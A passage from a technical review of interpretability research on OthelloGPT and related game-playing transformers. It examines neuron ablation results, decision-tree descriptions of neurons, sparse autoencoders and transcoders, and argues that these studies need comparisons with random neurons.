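A neuron that detected only the diagonal would be inactive in the control positions, so removing it there should do nothing.

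Singh and colleagues ran the test for all sixty playable squares. For each square, they used one diagonal pattern pointing towards the middle and one pattern along a row or column. They report that the two patterns always had the same Manhattan distance (rows plus columns) from the four centre squares. The distances can't be equal for every square unless they were measured from the square that the two patterns share. From the corner A0, for example, the diagonal ends at C2, two steps from the centre, while the row ends at A2, four steps away. Choosing the target at random should stop such differences from favouring either condition on average.

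The results below include a second version that excludes the twelve squares around the centre, leaving 48. The last three rows give the share of cases in which the move's probability fell below a given fraction of its original value.

| Effect of removing the neurons | Target, 60 squares | Control, 60 squares | Ratio | Target, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
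| Fall in the move's logit | 1.61 | 0.72 | 2.2 | 1.85 | 0.68 | 2.7 |
| Fall in its probability (points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Fall in legal-move accuracy (points) | 0.59 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 0.065 | 2.5 |
| Below 10% of original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 3.1 | 34.4% | 7.9% | 4.4 |
| Below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 3.1 | 23.9% | 4.0% | 6.0 |
| Below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 3.9 | 7.7% | 0.76% | 10.1 |

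On every measure, the neurons matter more when their own pattern makes the move legal. This is the best evidence so far that groups of neurons in OthelloGPT support a legal move because of one particular line.

However, ablation also has a substantial effect in control positions, where the logit falls 45% as much as in target positions in the test with sixty squares. The sets must therefore include neurons that are active without the target pattern. The search would produce such sets because it also returns neurons that respond to both patterns and neurons with loose rules such as "C0 empty AND D1 theirs". Singh and colleagues describe no step that removes neurons whose rules also cover the control pattern. Removing these neurons would show how much of the control effect comes from them.

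Other choices probably make the target effect too small. C0 has fourteen other patterns, and the filter excludes only the control, so a third line may keep the move's probability up. Singh and colleagues also don't specify, in their description of this test, whether the sets included layer 7 neurons. If the sets included the neurons that suppress legal moves, removing those neurons would have raised the logit and hidden part of the effect. Singh and colleagues attribute the incomplete effect to other, still unidentified mechanisms for predicting moves.

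### Why accuracy hardly moves

The logit falls by 1.6 on average, while accuracy falls by 0.6 points. As in the earlier example with eight legal moves, a move can lose most of its probability and still outrank every illegal one. With ten equally likely legal moves, lowering one logit by 1.6 multiplies that move's weight in the softmax by e^(−1.6) ≈ 0.20, so its probability falls from 0.10 to

0.20 / (9 + 0.20) ≈ 0.022.

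The move drops to tenth place but no further, because legal moves in Nanda's games scored about 9 logits above illegal ones.

Three examples from Singh and colleagues show how far a logit has to fall before accuracy drops. In the first, removing the neurons lowered the logit of D1 from 8.56 to 4.05, well above the illegal squares at about 2.19. In the second, D1 ended at 2.60, only just above the illegal squares at 2.26. Both cases count as correct, although in the second the model had almost stopped treating D1 as legal. In the third, D1 ended at 1.61, below some illegal squares, so the position counts as an error.

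The effect also varies widely around the average. With ten legal moves, a move's logit has to fall by about 2.4 for its probability to drop below 10% of its original value, by 3.1 to drop below 5%, and by 4.7 to drop below 1%. The average fall is only 1.6, yet in the table 28.7% of target cases reach the 10% threshold and 5.8% reach the 1% threshold. Removing the neurons must therefore have done very little in many other positions.

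### How much stronger than the control?

The study's abstract claims a degradation "approximately 5-10 fold stronger" than for control patterns. Over all sixty squares, none of the six measures reaches a ratio of five. Over the 48 squares, two do: the share of cases below 5% and the share below 1%. The average logit and probability fall two to three times as much as in the control.

The highest ratios come from the most extreme thresholds, as we would expect even if the difference between conditions were moderate. Suppose the drops in logit are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both conditions, and a mean of 1.6 for the target pattern and 0.7 for the control. The share of cases with a drop above 2.4 is then 2.3 times as high for the target as for the control, and the share above 4.7 is five times as high. The ratio therefore depends on the threshold as well as on how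 selective the neurons are.

Singh and colleagues introduced the 48-square version after finding weak results on the other twelve squares. They suggest that more of the neurons' behaviour is shared among squares near the centre. This is plausible, but removing the squares on which a method does worst will improve its average whatever the reason. If every square counts equally, the averages over 60 and 48 squares imply that the logit for the excluded twelve would have fallen by about 0.64 with the target pattern and 0.89 with the control. The neurons would then have mattered less for their own pattern than for the control.

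These derived figures can't be exactly right, because the same calculation gives an impossible share, slightly below zero, for target cases under 1%. The researchers may have weighted squares by the number of positions, or drawn new random assignments for the second version. Still, the neurons were clearly much less selective on squares near the centre, and a fair summary of the experiment has to include them.

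Fixing the 48 squares in advance and repeating the comparison on new games could show whether OthelloGPT's stronger result holds up. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* reports a similar check on GPT-2 small. Five selected heads seemed to matter more for a copying task than for arithmetic, with a p-value of 0.078 against randomly chosen heads. The researcher then committed to a single larger rerun, in which the p-value rose to 0.274.

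### Detecting a flip and writing it down

A decision tree describes when a neuron fires, but not its output weights. Singh and colleagues show why this matters with neurons that detect the condition "the last move flipped G2". A disc that has just been flipped counts as "theirs", so we would expect such a neuron to write "G2 is theirs" into the residual stream.

Singh and colleagues ranked neurons by how well their trees' rules matched the condition, then compared the output weights of the top four with the probe directions. The first two neurons write "G2 is theirs". The other two have different functions related to G2, which the paper does not identify. All four detect the flip well, so they would appear to have the same function if described only by their inputs.

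Ranking neurons by direct attribution instead finds those that push the reading of G2 towards "theirs", including any that do so for reasons other than a flip. Each list can therefore include neurons that the other would exclude. The layer 7 pattern neurons are a more extreme example, because they detect a legal move and then lower its logit. Singh and colleagues describe their software as mapping game behaviours to the neurons that implement them, but the search establishes only which neurons should fire.

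Language-model researchers have found the same gap. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared descriptions based on the inputs that activate a neuron or feature with descriptions based on its effect on the output. Input-based descriptions were generally better at predicting what would activate it, while output-based descriptions were generally better at predicting what it would make the model write. The differences reached 15 to 30 percentage points in some cases, and combining the two kinds of description usually worked best.

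In one example, a feature responds to sentences about business and competition, and its output promotes the concept of war. It would be hard to guess either from the other, but they fit together because the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Their output-based method that needs the least compute multiplies a feature's output direction by the unembedding matrix and lists the words with the highest and lowest scores. In OthelloGPT, this means computing the sixty products v · u(m) that Nanda used for L5N1393. Adding these products to each tree would take almost no extra compute and would give descriptions such as "fires when the diagonal makes C0 legal, and lowers C0".

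### Descriptions that match no better than chance once tested

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives a stronger warning. It examines descriptions that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. Each description had a score for how well it predicted the neuron's activation on ten text excerpts, five of which were among the excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 descriptions with scores of at least 0.8. Only 0.6% of the neurons had descriptions that scored this high.

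They first tested whether the descriptions matched the neurons' activity. For each description, they generated sentences containing words that fitted it, and they searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron. The neurons fired on 64% of the words that fitted their descriptions, and 50% of the words they fired on fitted, giving an average F1 score of 0.56. One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on days only after the word "on", and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Ten excerpts had been too few to reveal this.

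The second test was causal. For example, the model completes the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a set of neurons encodes the year, replacing their activations with those from the same prompt about 2000 should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues built such tasks for numbers, places, verb tense and other concepts. For each task, they ranked a layer's neurons in three ways and swapped the activations of the top K%, for several values of K.

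On most tasks, swapping the neurons that GPT-4 had described as representing the concept changed the answer about as often as swapping randomly chosen neurons. The exception was numbers, where the GPT-4 neurons had a clear but modest advantage. If Huang and colleagues had not included random neurons for comparison, the GPT-4 sets could have looked causally important, because swapping more neurons always had more effect and swapping a whole layer worked on every task.

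The third ranking did much better. It used the neurons' actual activations, favouring neurons that were high on words for the concept and low on other words. In the first layer, its top 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. How closely neurons' activations match a concept can therefore be a good guide to which neurons matter, at least for groups of hundreds of neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron was enough.

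Singh and colleagues' method resembles this third ranking more than it does GPT-4's descriptions, because it fits a tree to the neuron's activation over hundreds of thousands of positions. The tree's rules are also exact, whereas an English description such as "related to pizza" leaves it unclear whether pasta counts. Huang and colleagues suggest that formal languages may suit explanations better than English because they avoid this ambiguity.

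### The missing comparison with random neurons

Singh and colleagues ablated the same neurons on different positions to test whether the effect depends on the pattern. They report no ablation of random sets of neurons of the same size, which would test whether these neurons matter more than others. The two tests can give different results. In the GPT-2 study, the five heads had an average effect of 0.41 on the log-probability of the right answer, compared with 0.03 for random sets and 0.05 for random sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind matched the five heads, yet the evidence that their effect was specific to the copying task was weak.

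The gap matters most for the first intervention. Removing the rule-based neurons in layer 5 alone takes out 913 neurons, or 45% of the layer, and removing the same number at random might also cause a sharp drop. The result therefore shows that the network needs something in this large group, but not that the neurons with good trees are more important than the rest.

In the targeted test, the control positions partly serve the same purpose as ablating random sets of neurons. A generally disruptive ablation would damage C0 in both kinds of position, so the difference between them is hard to explain by disruption alone. Ablating random sets would still help to interpret the control effect of 0.72. If it lowered the logit by 0.05, most of the control effect would come from neurons that support C0 through several patterns, whereas a drop of 0.5 would mean that most of it was general damage.

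Such comparisons are common in work on language models. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) switched off 5,228 neurons linked to parts of speech, about 1.1% of a model's total. This changed the next word's part of speech in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% when the same number of neurons in each layer were chosen at random. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), which averages over ten random sets, calls the comparison recommended and common practice.

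Ten random sets may be too few, because a randomly chosen set of neurons would do more damage than all ten one time in eleven. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) found that ablating most random sets does little harm, but a few sets happen to include neurons on which the model depends heavily, so the spread of results kept growing as more sets were drawn. It therefore also compared the neurons for each of 16 constructs with 320 random sets. At the end of training, ablating a construct's neurons did more damage than ablating any of the random sets for only eight of the 16 constructs.

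For OthelloGPT, sampling from all 16,384 neurons would make the comparison too easy, because most of them would be nearly inactive at any given position. A harder test would draw several hundred sets of neurons from the same layers, using only those active when the diagonal makes C0 legal. If ablating the neurons selected by the trees still lowered C0's logit much more than ablating these sets, the rules would be capturing more than whether a neuron is active. Singh and colleagues have published their code and trees, so the test would require no new training.

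## Neurons compared with learned features, on a smaller board

The decision trees of Singh and colleagues left more than half of the neurons in layer 5 unexplained, perhaps because neurons are the wrong unit to describe. Many researchers suspect they are, and instead study features learned from a model's activations. In the master's thesis *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) extracts such features from a transformer that plays Othello on a 6×6 board, then fits decision trees to them.

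### Superposition

The main argument against using neurons as the unit of analysis is superposition, which researchers had already found in language models with sparse probing. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features. Feature A activates neuron 1, feature B activates neuron 2, and feature C activates both at a strength of 0.7. Neuron 1 then fires for A or C, so it doesn't appear to follow a rule if A and C are unrelated. A dictionary with the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7) separates the features, as long as A and B are never both active at 0.7.

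A single layer of OthelloGPT has enough neurons to use a separate one for each legal-move pattern, so the patterns alone don't force the network into superposition. The same is true of Zhang's network, where a layer has 512 neurons and the 6×6 board has 360 directed lines of three or more squares, of which 316 can make a move legal. But the same neurons may also serve other functions, and training doesn't reward using a separate neuron for each pattern.

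### From nine features to a benchmark

In symbols, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b,

where each d is a learned direction, b is a constant vector and most of the strengths f are zero. Training balances the accuracy of the approximation against the number or size of the non-zero strengths.

In early 2024, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 1,024 features recovered few of the board properties that linear probes could read from a retrained copy of OthelloGPT. The probes read 180 properties, such as "this square is mine", from layer 6, each with an area under the ROC curve above 0.9. Only nine SAE features exceeded 0.9 for any of these properties, and all nine detected empty squares. Changing the SAE's design and using earlier layers raised the count to 33. The copy played poorly, with a 5% error rate, but a team working on the original network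 reported very similar results.

The penalty on active features may explain the failure. Every square is mine, theirs or empty, so a dictionary of single-square features would need 64 active features for every board. Features for common clusters of discs can describe the same board with fewer. If this explanation is right, a property can be missing from the dictionary even though the network represents and uses it.

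Karvonen and colleagues turned this kind of check into a benchmark, training more than 500 SAEs on OthelloGPT and as many on a chess model. Besides coverage, they measure how well an SAE's features reconstruct the board:

1. On 1,000 games, list every disc position that a feature predicts with a precision of at least 0.95.
2. On 1,000 other games, mark those positions as present whenever the feature fires.
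3. Compare the resulting board with the true one, using F1.

A feature for a cluster of discs can contribute fully to this score, because the score requires features to have high precision but not high recall. Coverage would give the same feature a low score for each disc in the cluster.

Later SAEs reconstruct the board much better, though the result depends heavily on their design. Cao and colleagues compared eight types of SAE after layer 5 of OthelloGPT, each with 8,192 features and about the same number active. Board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) argues that SAEs are better than linear probes for finding features made of several parts, because probes mainly detect whatever helps with classification.

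### Replacing an MLP with a transcoder

Zhang's network has six layers and a residual stream of 128 numbers. After training on random games, 99.62% of its top K moves were legal, where K is the number of legal moves. Zhang trained an SAE on the residual stream after each layer and a transcoder for each MLP. A transcoder takes the MLP's input x and produces a substitute for its output:

z = W(in) x + b(in)

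h = z for each feature whose z exceeds its own learned threshold, and 0 otherwise

output = W(out) h + b(out)

Like a neuron, each feature has input weights, a switch and output weights, so it can compute an AND as the hand-built neuron for C0 does. But Zhang's transcoders have 8,192 features, sixteen times the number of neurons they replace, and few are active at once. On average, between 10 and 30 features were active per move in layers 0 to 4, and 228 in layer 5.

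The rest of the network stayed frozen while each transcoder or SAE learned to minimise

the loss on the next move + λ × the number of active features.

With any one of the twelve replacements, the share of legal moves in the top K stayed within 0.33 points of the original. Zhang concludes that features without a clear meaning must reflect the network's own representations, not a flaw in training. This doesn't follow, because the loss doesn't compare a transcoder's output with the MLP's. A transcoder that predicted moves equally well by a different computation would achieve the same loss. Top-K accuracy can also stay the same when probabilities among the legal moves change a lot.

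### How many features a tree can describe

Zhang's decision trees could use about 700 yes-or-no properties of a game, including disc colours, flips, recent moves, squares not yet played and the number of legal moves. The trees had up to ten levels and predicted whether a feature was on, not how strongly. The table gives the share of features whose trees scored above two F1 thresholds.

| Layer | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | SAE, above 0.99 | SAE, above 0.90 |
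|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

At the 0.99 threshold, the share falls with every layer, and Zhang concludes that deeper layers use complex, distributed representations. At the 0.90 threshold, however, the transcoder share falls until layer 3 and then recovers to 71%, while the SAE share is higher in layers 1 to 4 than in layer 0. Many deep features therefore follow a rule closely without matching it exactly, although Zhang notes that most of the layer 5 trees are too deep for a person to understand.

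The scores would probably be lower in ordinary play. Zhang built the data for each tree from equal numbers of positions with the feature on and off, but the average transcoder feature that ever fires is on for only 1% to 7% of moves. As the earlier base-rate example showed, a rule that scores 0.99 on balanced data can do much worse when the feature is this rare. Zhang also included features with as few as three positive examples, for which a perfect score means little.

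To test whether better classifiers would help, Zhang compared the trees with random forests, which combine the votes of 100 trees. For about 70% of features, a single tree and a forest both scored above 0.9. Neither scored above 0.9 for 13% of transcoder features and 20% of SAE features, which suggests the list of 700 properties lacks something these features respond to.

The clearest features in layer 0 record simple facts, such as the last move or that nobody has yet played on a certain square. One in layer 4 detects that B2 holds an opponent's piece. None of Zhang's examples detects a pattern that makes a move legal, although a tree could express a three-square pattern in four tests. In layers 3 to 5, 119 transcoder features scored above 0.99. If each detected a different legal-move pattern, they would cover 38% of the 316 patterns. Lin and colleagues found that neurons in layers 4 to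 6 of the larger OthelloGPT classified about 75% of patterns at the same threshold. The networks and sampling methods differ, but these results give no sign that learned features reveal legal-move rules better than neurons do.

Zhang also removed transcoder features, least active first, as long as top-K accuracy stayed at about 99.5%. In layer 5, 800 of 3,151 features remained, and only two of them had F1 scores above 0.99. Precise rule detectors may still be important. A detector for a rare pattern is seldom active, so the procedure would remove it early, and average accuracy would barely change.

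### Six interventions in one game

Zhang tested the features causally by changing their activations in a single 32-move game. The experiment closest to the outflanking rule used the position after the eighth move, when B1 and B2 both held the opponent's discs. When Zhang zeroed nine layer-4 transcoder features with rules about B2, the probability of B0 rose from 0.02% to 7.4%. B0 was illegal on the real board but would have been legal if B2 had held the current player's disc, because B0 and B2 would then have outflanked B1. Zeroing one unrelated feature left the probability of B0 at 0.02%.

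Layer 5 therefore seems to apply the outflanking rule to the altered board, but only in part. A2 and A3 are legal in this position only because B2 is theirs, so they should have lost nearly all their probability, but their combined probability fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%. It fell further, to 17.5%, when Zhang zeroed just three of the nine features, so the nine don't simply combine to represent "B2 is theirs". The same kind of intervention in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect.

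A test in layer 0 gave a clearer result. Zhang swapped the activations of two features that each mark a particular last move. The probability of a square that would have been legal only after the other move rose from 0.05% to 14.1%, while the probability of the squares that were legal only after the real move fell from 12.7% to 0.2%. Removing a different feature, in layer 1, raised the total probability of legal moves after the third move from 75% to 91%. Before the removal, a quarter of the probability was on illegal squares, even though average accuracy was above 99%.

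The remaining experiments also concerned the history of play or the colour of a disc. None of the six tested a feature for a legal-move pattern, so none is a counterpart to Singh and colleagues' controlled ablations. Zhang presents them as case studies because each feature is active in only a small share of positions.

### The missing comparison with raw neurons

Zhang argues that superposition limited Singh and colleagues' trees to an R² of about 0.8, and that sparse features overcome this limit because their F1 scores exceed 0.99. But R² measures how well a tree predicts the strength of an activation, while F1 here measures only how well it predicts whether the activation is on or off. Zhang's trees also had more than twice as many properties to choose from and could be more than twice as deep. Lin and colleagues' 610 neurons had already passed 0.99 without a learned dictionary. Fitting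 Zhang's trees to the 3,072 neurons of Zhang's own network would be a fairer test, but Zhang doesn't report this.

Another 6×6 network contains at least one neuron that should do well on such a test. The network has eight layers and six million parameters, and its top-ranked move is illegal only 0.03% of the time. The input weights of neuron L5N415 match "F2 empty, F3 theirs, F4 mine", where F2, F3 and F4 are that network's labels for three neighbouring squares on an edge. Its output weights promote F2. Neuron L5N1393 in the 8×8 network has the same form, so training has produced this kind of neuron at least twice, on boards of different sizes.

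The evidence for L5N415 comes only from its weights, which can't show whether all three conditions must hold before it fires. Its output overlaps with the directions for "E3 is theirs" and "D4 is mine". Those two squares lie on a diagonal from F2, and in those states they could also make F2 a legal move, so the overlap probably reflects a correlation learned in training. As with L5N1393's slight boost to D1, the neuron's output is less precise than the rule.

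### Directions that separate legal from illegal moves

Cao and colleagues looked for legality in OthelloGPT without dividing the network into neurons or features. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move: onto an occupied square, onto an empty square without outflanking anything, and onto a square that would be legal only for the other player. In 800 games, they replaced a move with an illegal one of each kind and left all earlier moves unchanged. They then trained linear probes on the residual stream after layer 5, at the position of the replaced move.

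A probe that classified moves as legal or illegal was right 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second probe, which also identified the kind of violation, was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worst on moves onto occupied squares, with an F1 score of 0.64, although this violation takes the least computation to recognise.

These probes judge the move just played, whereas a pattern neuron helps predict the next one. OthelloGPT trained only on legal games, so training did not reward a signal for illegal moves. The probes may instead detect how an impossible move disrupts the network's representation of the board. In support of this, Cao and colleagues detected illegal moves better than chance without any labels, by checking whether the residual stream changed less than usual from one move to the next. They leave open whether shifting the activations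 along the probes' directions would change what the network does.

Even a probe that perfectly identified the next legal moves would not show which neurons compute them. Its reading is a sum of contributions from many components, like the reading of C4 in the case study of L1N421. The reading would be the same whether one neuron contributed 6 or sixty neurons contributed 0.1 each. The probe might also combine several directions that different neurons write for other purposes. To find the responsible neurons, researchers could rank them by direct attribution to the reading and then ablate the highest-ranked ones. They would still have to test whether the network uses the probe's direction to choose moves.

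### Other rules and other games

In *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), transformers learn two variants of Othello at once, which offers a way to test whether the same neurons serve different rules. One variant keeps the usual rule for legal moves but flips only the outermost two of the outflanked discs. Another allows any move next to one of the player's own discs and removes outflanked discs from the board. Chawla and colleagues found that a probe trained on one game could be used to edit the board representation of another almost as well as that game's own probe.

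The analysis concerns directions and layers, but it suggests predictions about neurons. A network that learns ordinary Othello and the first variant could use the same legal-move neurons for both but would need different disc-flipping neurons for each. With the second variant, a neuron for the C0 diagonal should affect C0 only when the network is playing ordinary Othello.

The closest chess studies analyze attention heads or learned features to examine how networks choose good moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) ablates heads that follow the movement of one type of piece, and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) removes each of a model's 128 heads in turn. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) finds that learned features can be as redundant as neurons.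 Blocking three features that carry information about a bishop lowered the probability of a checkmating queen move only from 28.8% to 23.4%, while pushing the activations strongly against the same features lowered it to 0.7%. The study attributes the weak effect of removing any single feature to similar features in other layers.

The nearest parallel to a legal-move neuron comes from Sudoku. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions. They found neurons in its last MLP that each detect when only one digit remains possible in a particular cell and promote that digit. Earlier layers already strongly favour the correct digit, so these neurons mainly amplify an existing answer. OthelloGPT's last-layer pattern neurons instead lower the scores of legal moves.

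Kniazev and Fijalkow also show that results depend heavily on which properties a researcher looks for. Their probes for the digit in each cell never exceeded 80% accuracy, but their probes for whether a digit was already present in a row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. Editing the directions found by this second set of probes changed the network's top prediction in 99% of cases. The network represents the puzzle in terms of its constraints, and Zhang's unexplained features may likewise follow rules that the 700 properties can't express.

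### The case for neurons and the case against

A network's architecture determines which neurons it has, whereas the features in a learned dictionary depend on the dictionary's size, sparsity penalty and training details. When Zhang used momentum, a common optimiser setting, too many features stopped activating and average accuracy fell from 99.5% to about 98.4%. A dictionary can also omit part of what the network computes. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs show that good benchmark scores don't guarantee meaningful features.

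Neurons are also worth examining because they are a natural set of axes, unlike the residual stream's 512 coordinates. Researchers could rotate those coordinates and adjust the weights that read and write the stream, and the network would do almost the same computation. They can't do this with neuron activations, because the GELU acts on each neuron separately.

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons overlooked this difference. Researchers comparing SAE features with neurons in language models often used the coordinates of an MLP's output, after the output weights had mixed the neurons together. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from the neurons' own activations needed about a hundredth as many units as circuits built from those coordinates. With a better method for estimating each unit's effect, they were as small as circuits built from SAE features and just as faithful to the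 model. Changing one neuron's activation made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of the questions tested.

But a small circuit can still be hard to read. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method returned 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing five of the groups altered the model's top answer, but changing the group for "state" did not. They regard the number of neurons as a limitation and want better ways to cluster them. They also suggest that the gated MLPs of newer language models may encourage sparsity. OthelloGPT's MLPs have no gates, so the result may not carry over to it.

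A group of neurons may be the better unit when several share a rule, as L1N421, L1N1845 and L1N865 do when they push the same squares towards "theirs". For legal moves, researchers could compare neurons with transcoder features by training transcoders on OthelloGPT and testing both on the C0 diagonal. They would find the smallest set of neurons, and the smallest set of transcoder features, whose removal halves C0's probability when only the diagonal makes it legal. The better unit would be the one whose set is smaller and whose removal harms the prediction less when a row makes C0 legal instead.
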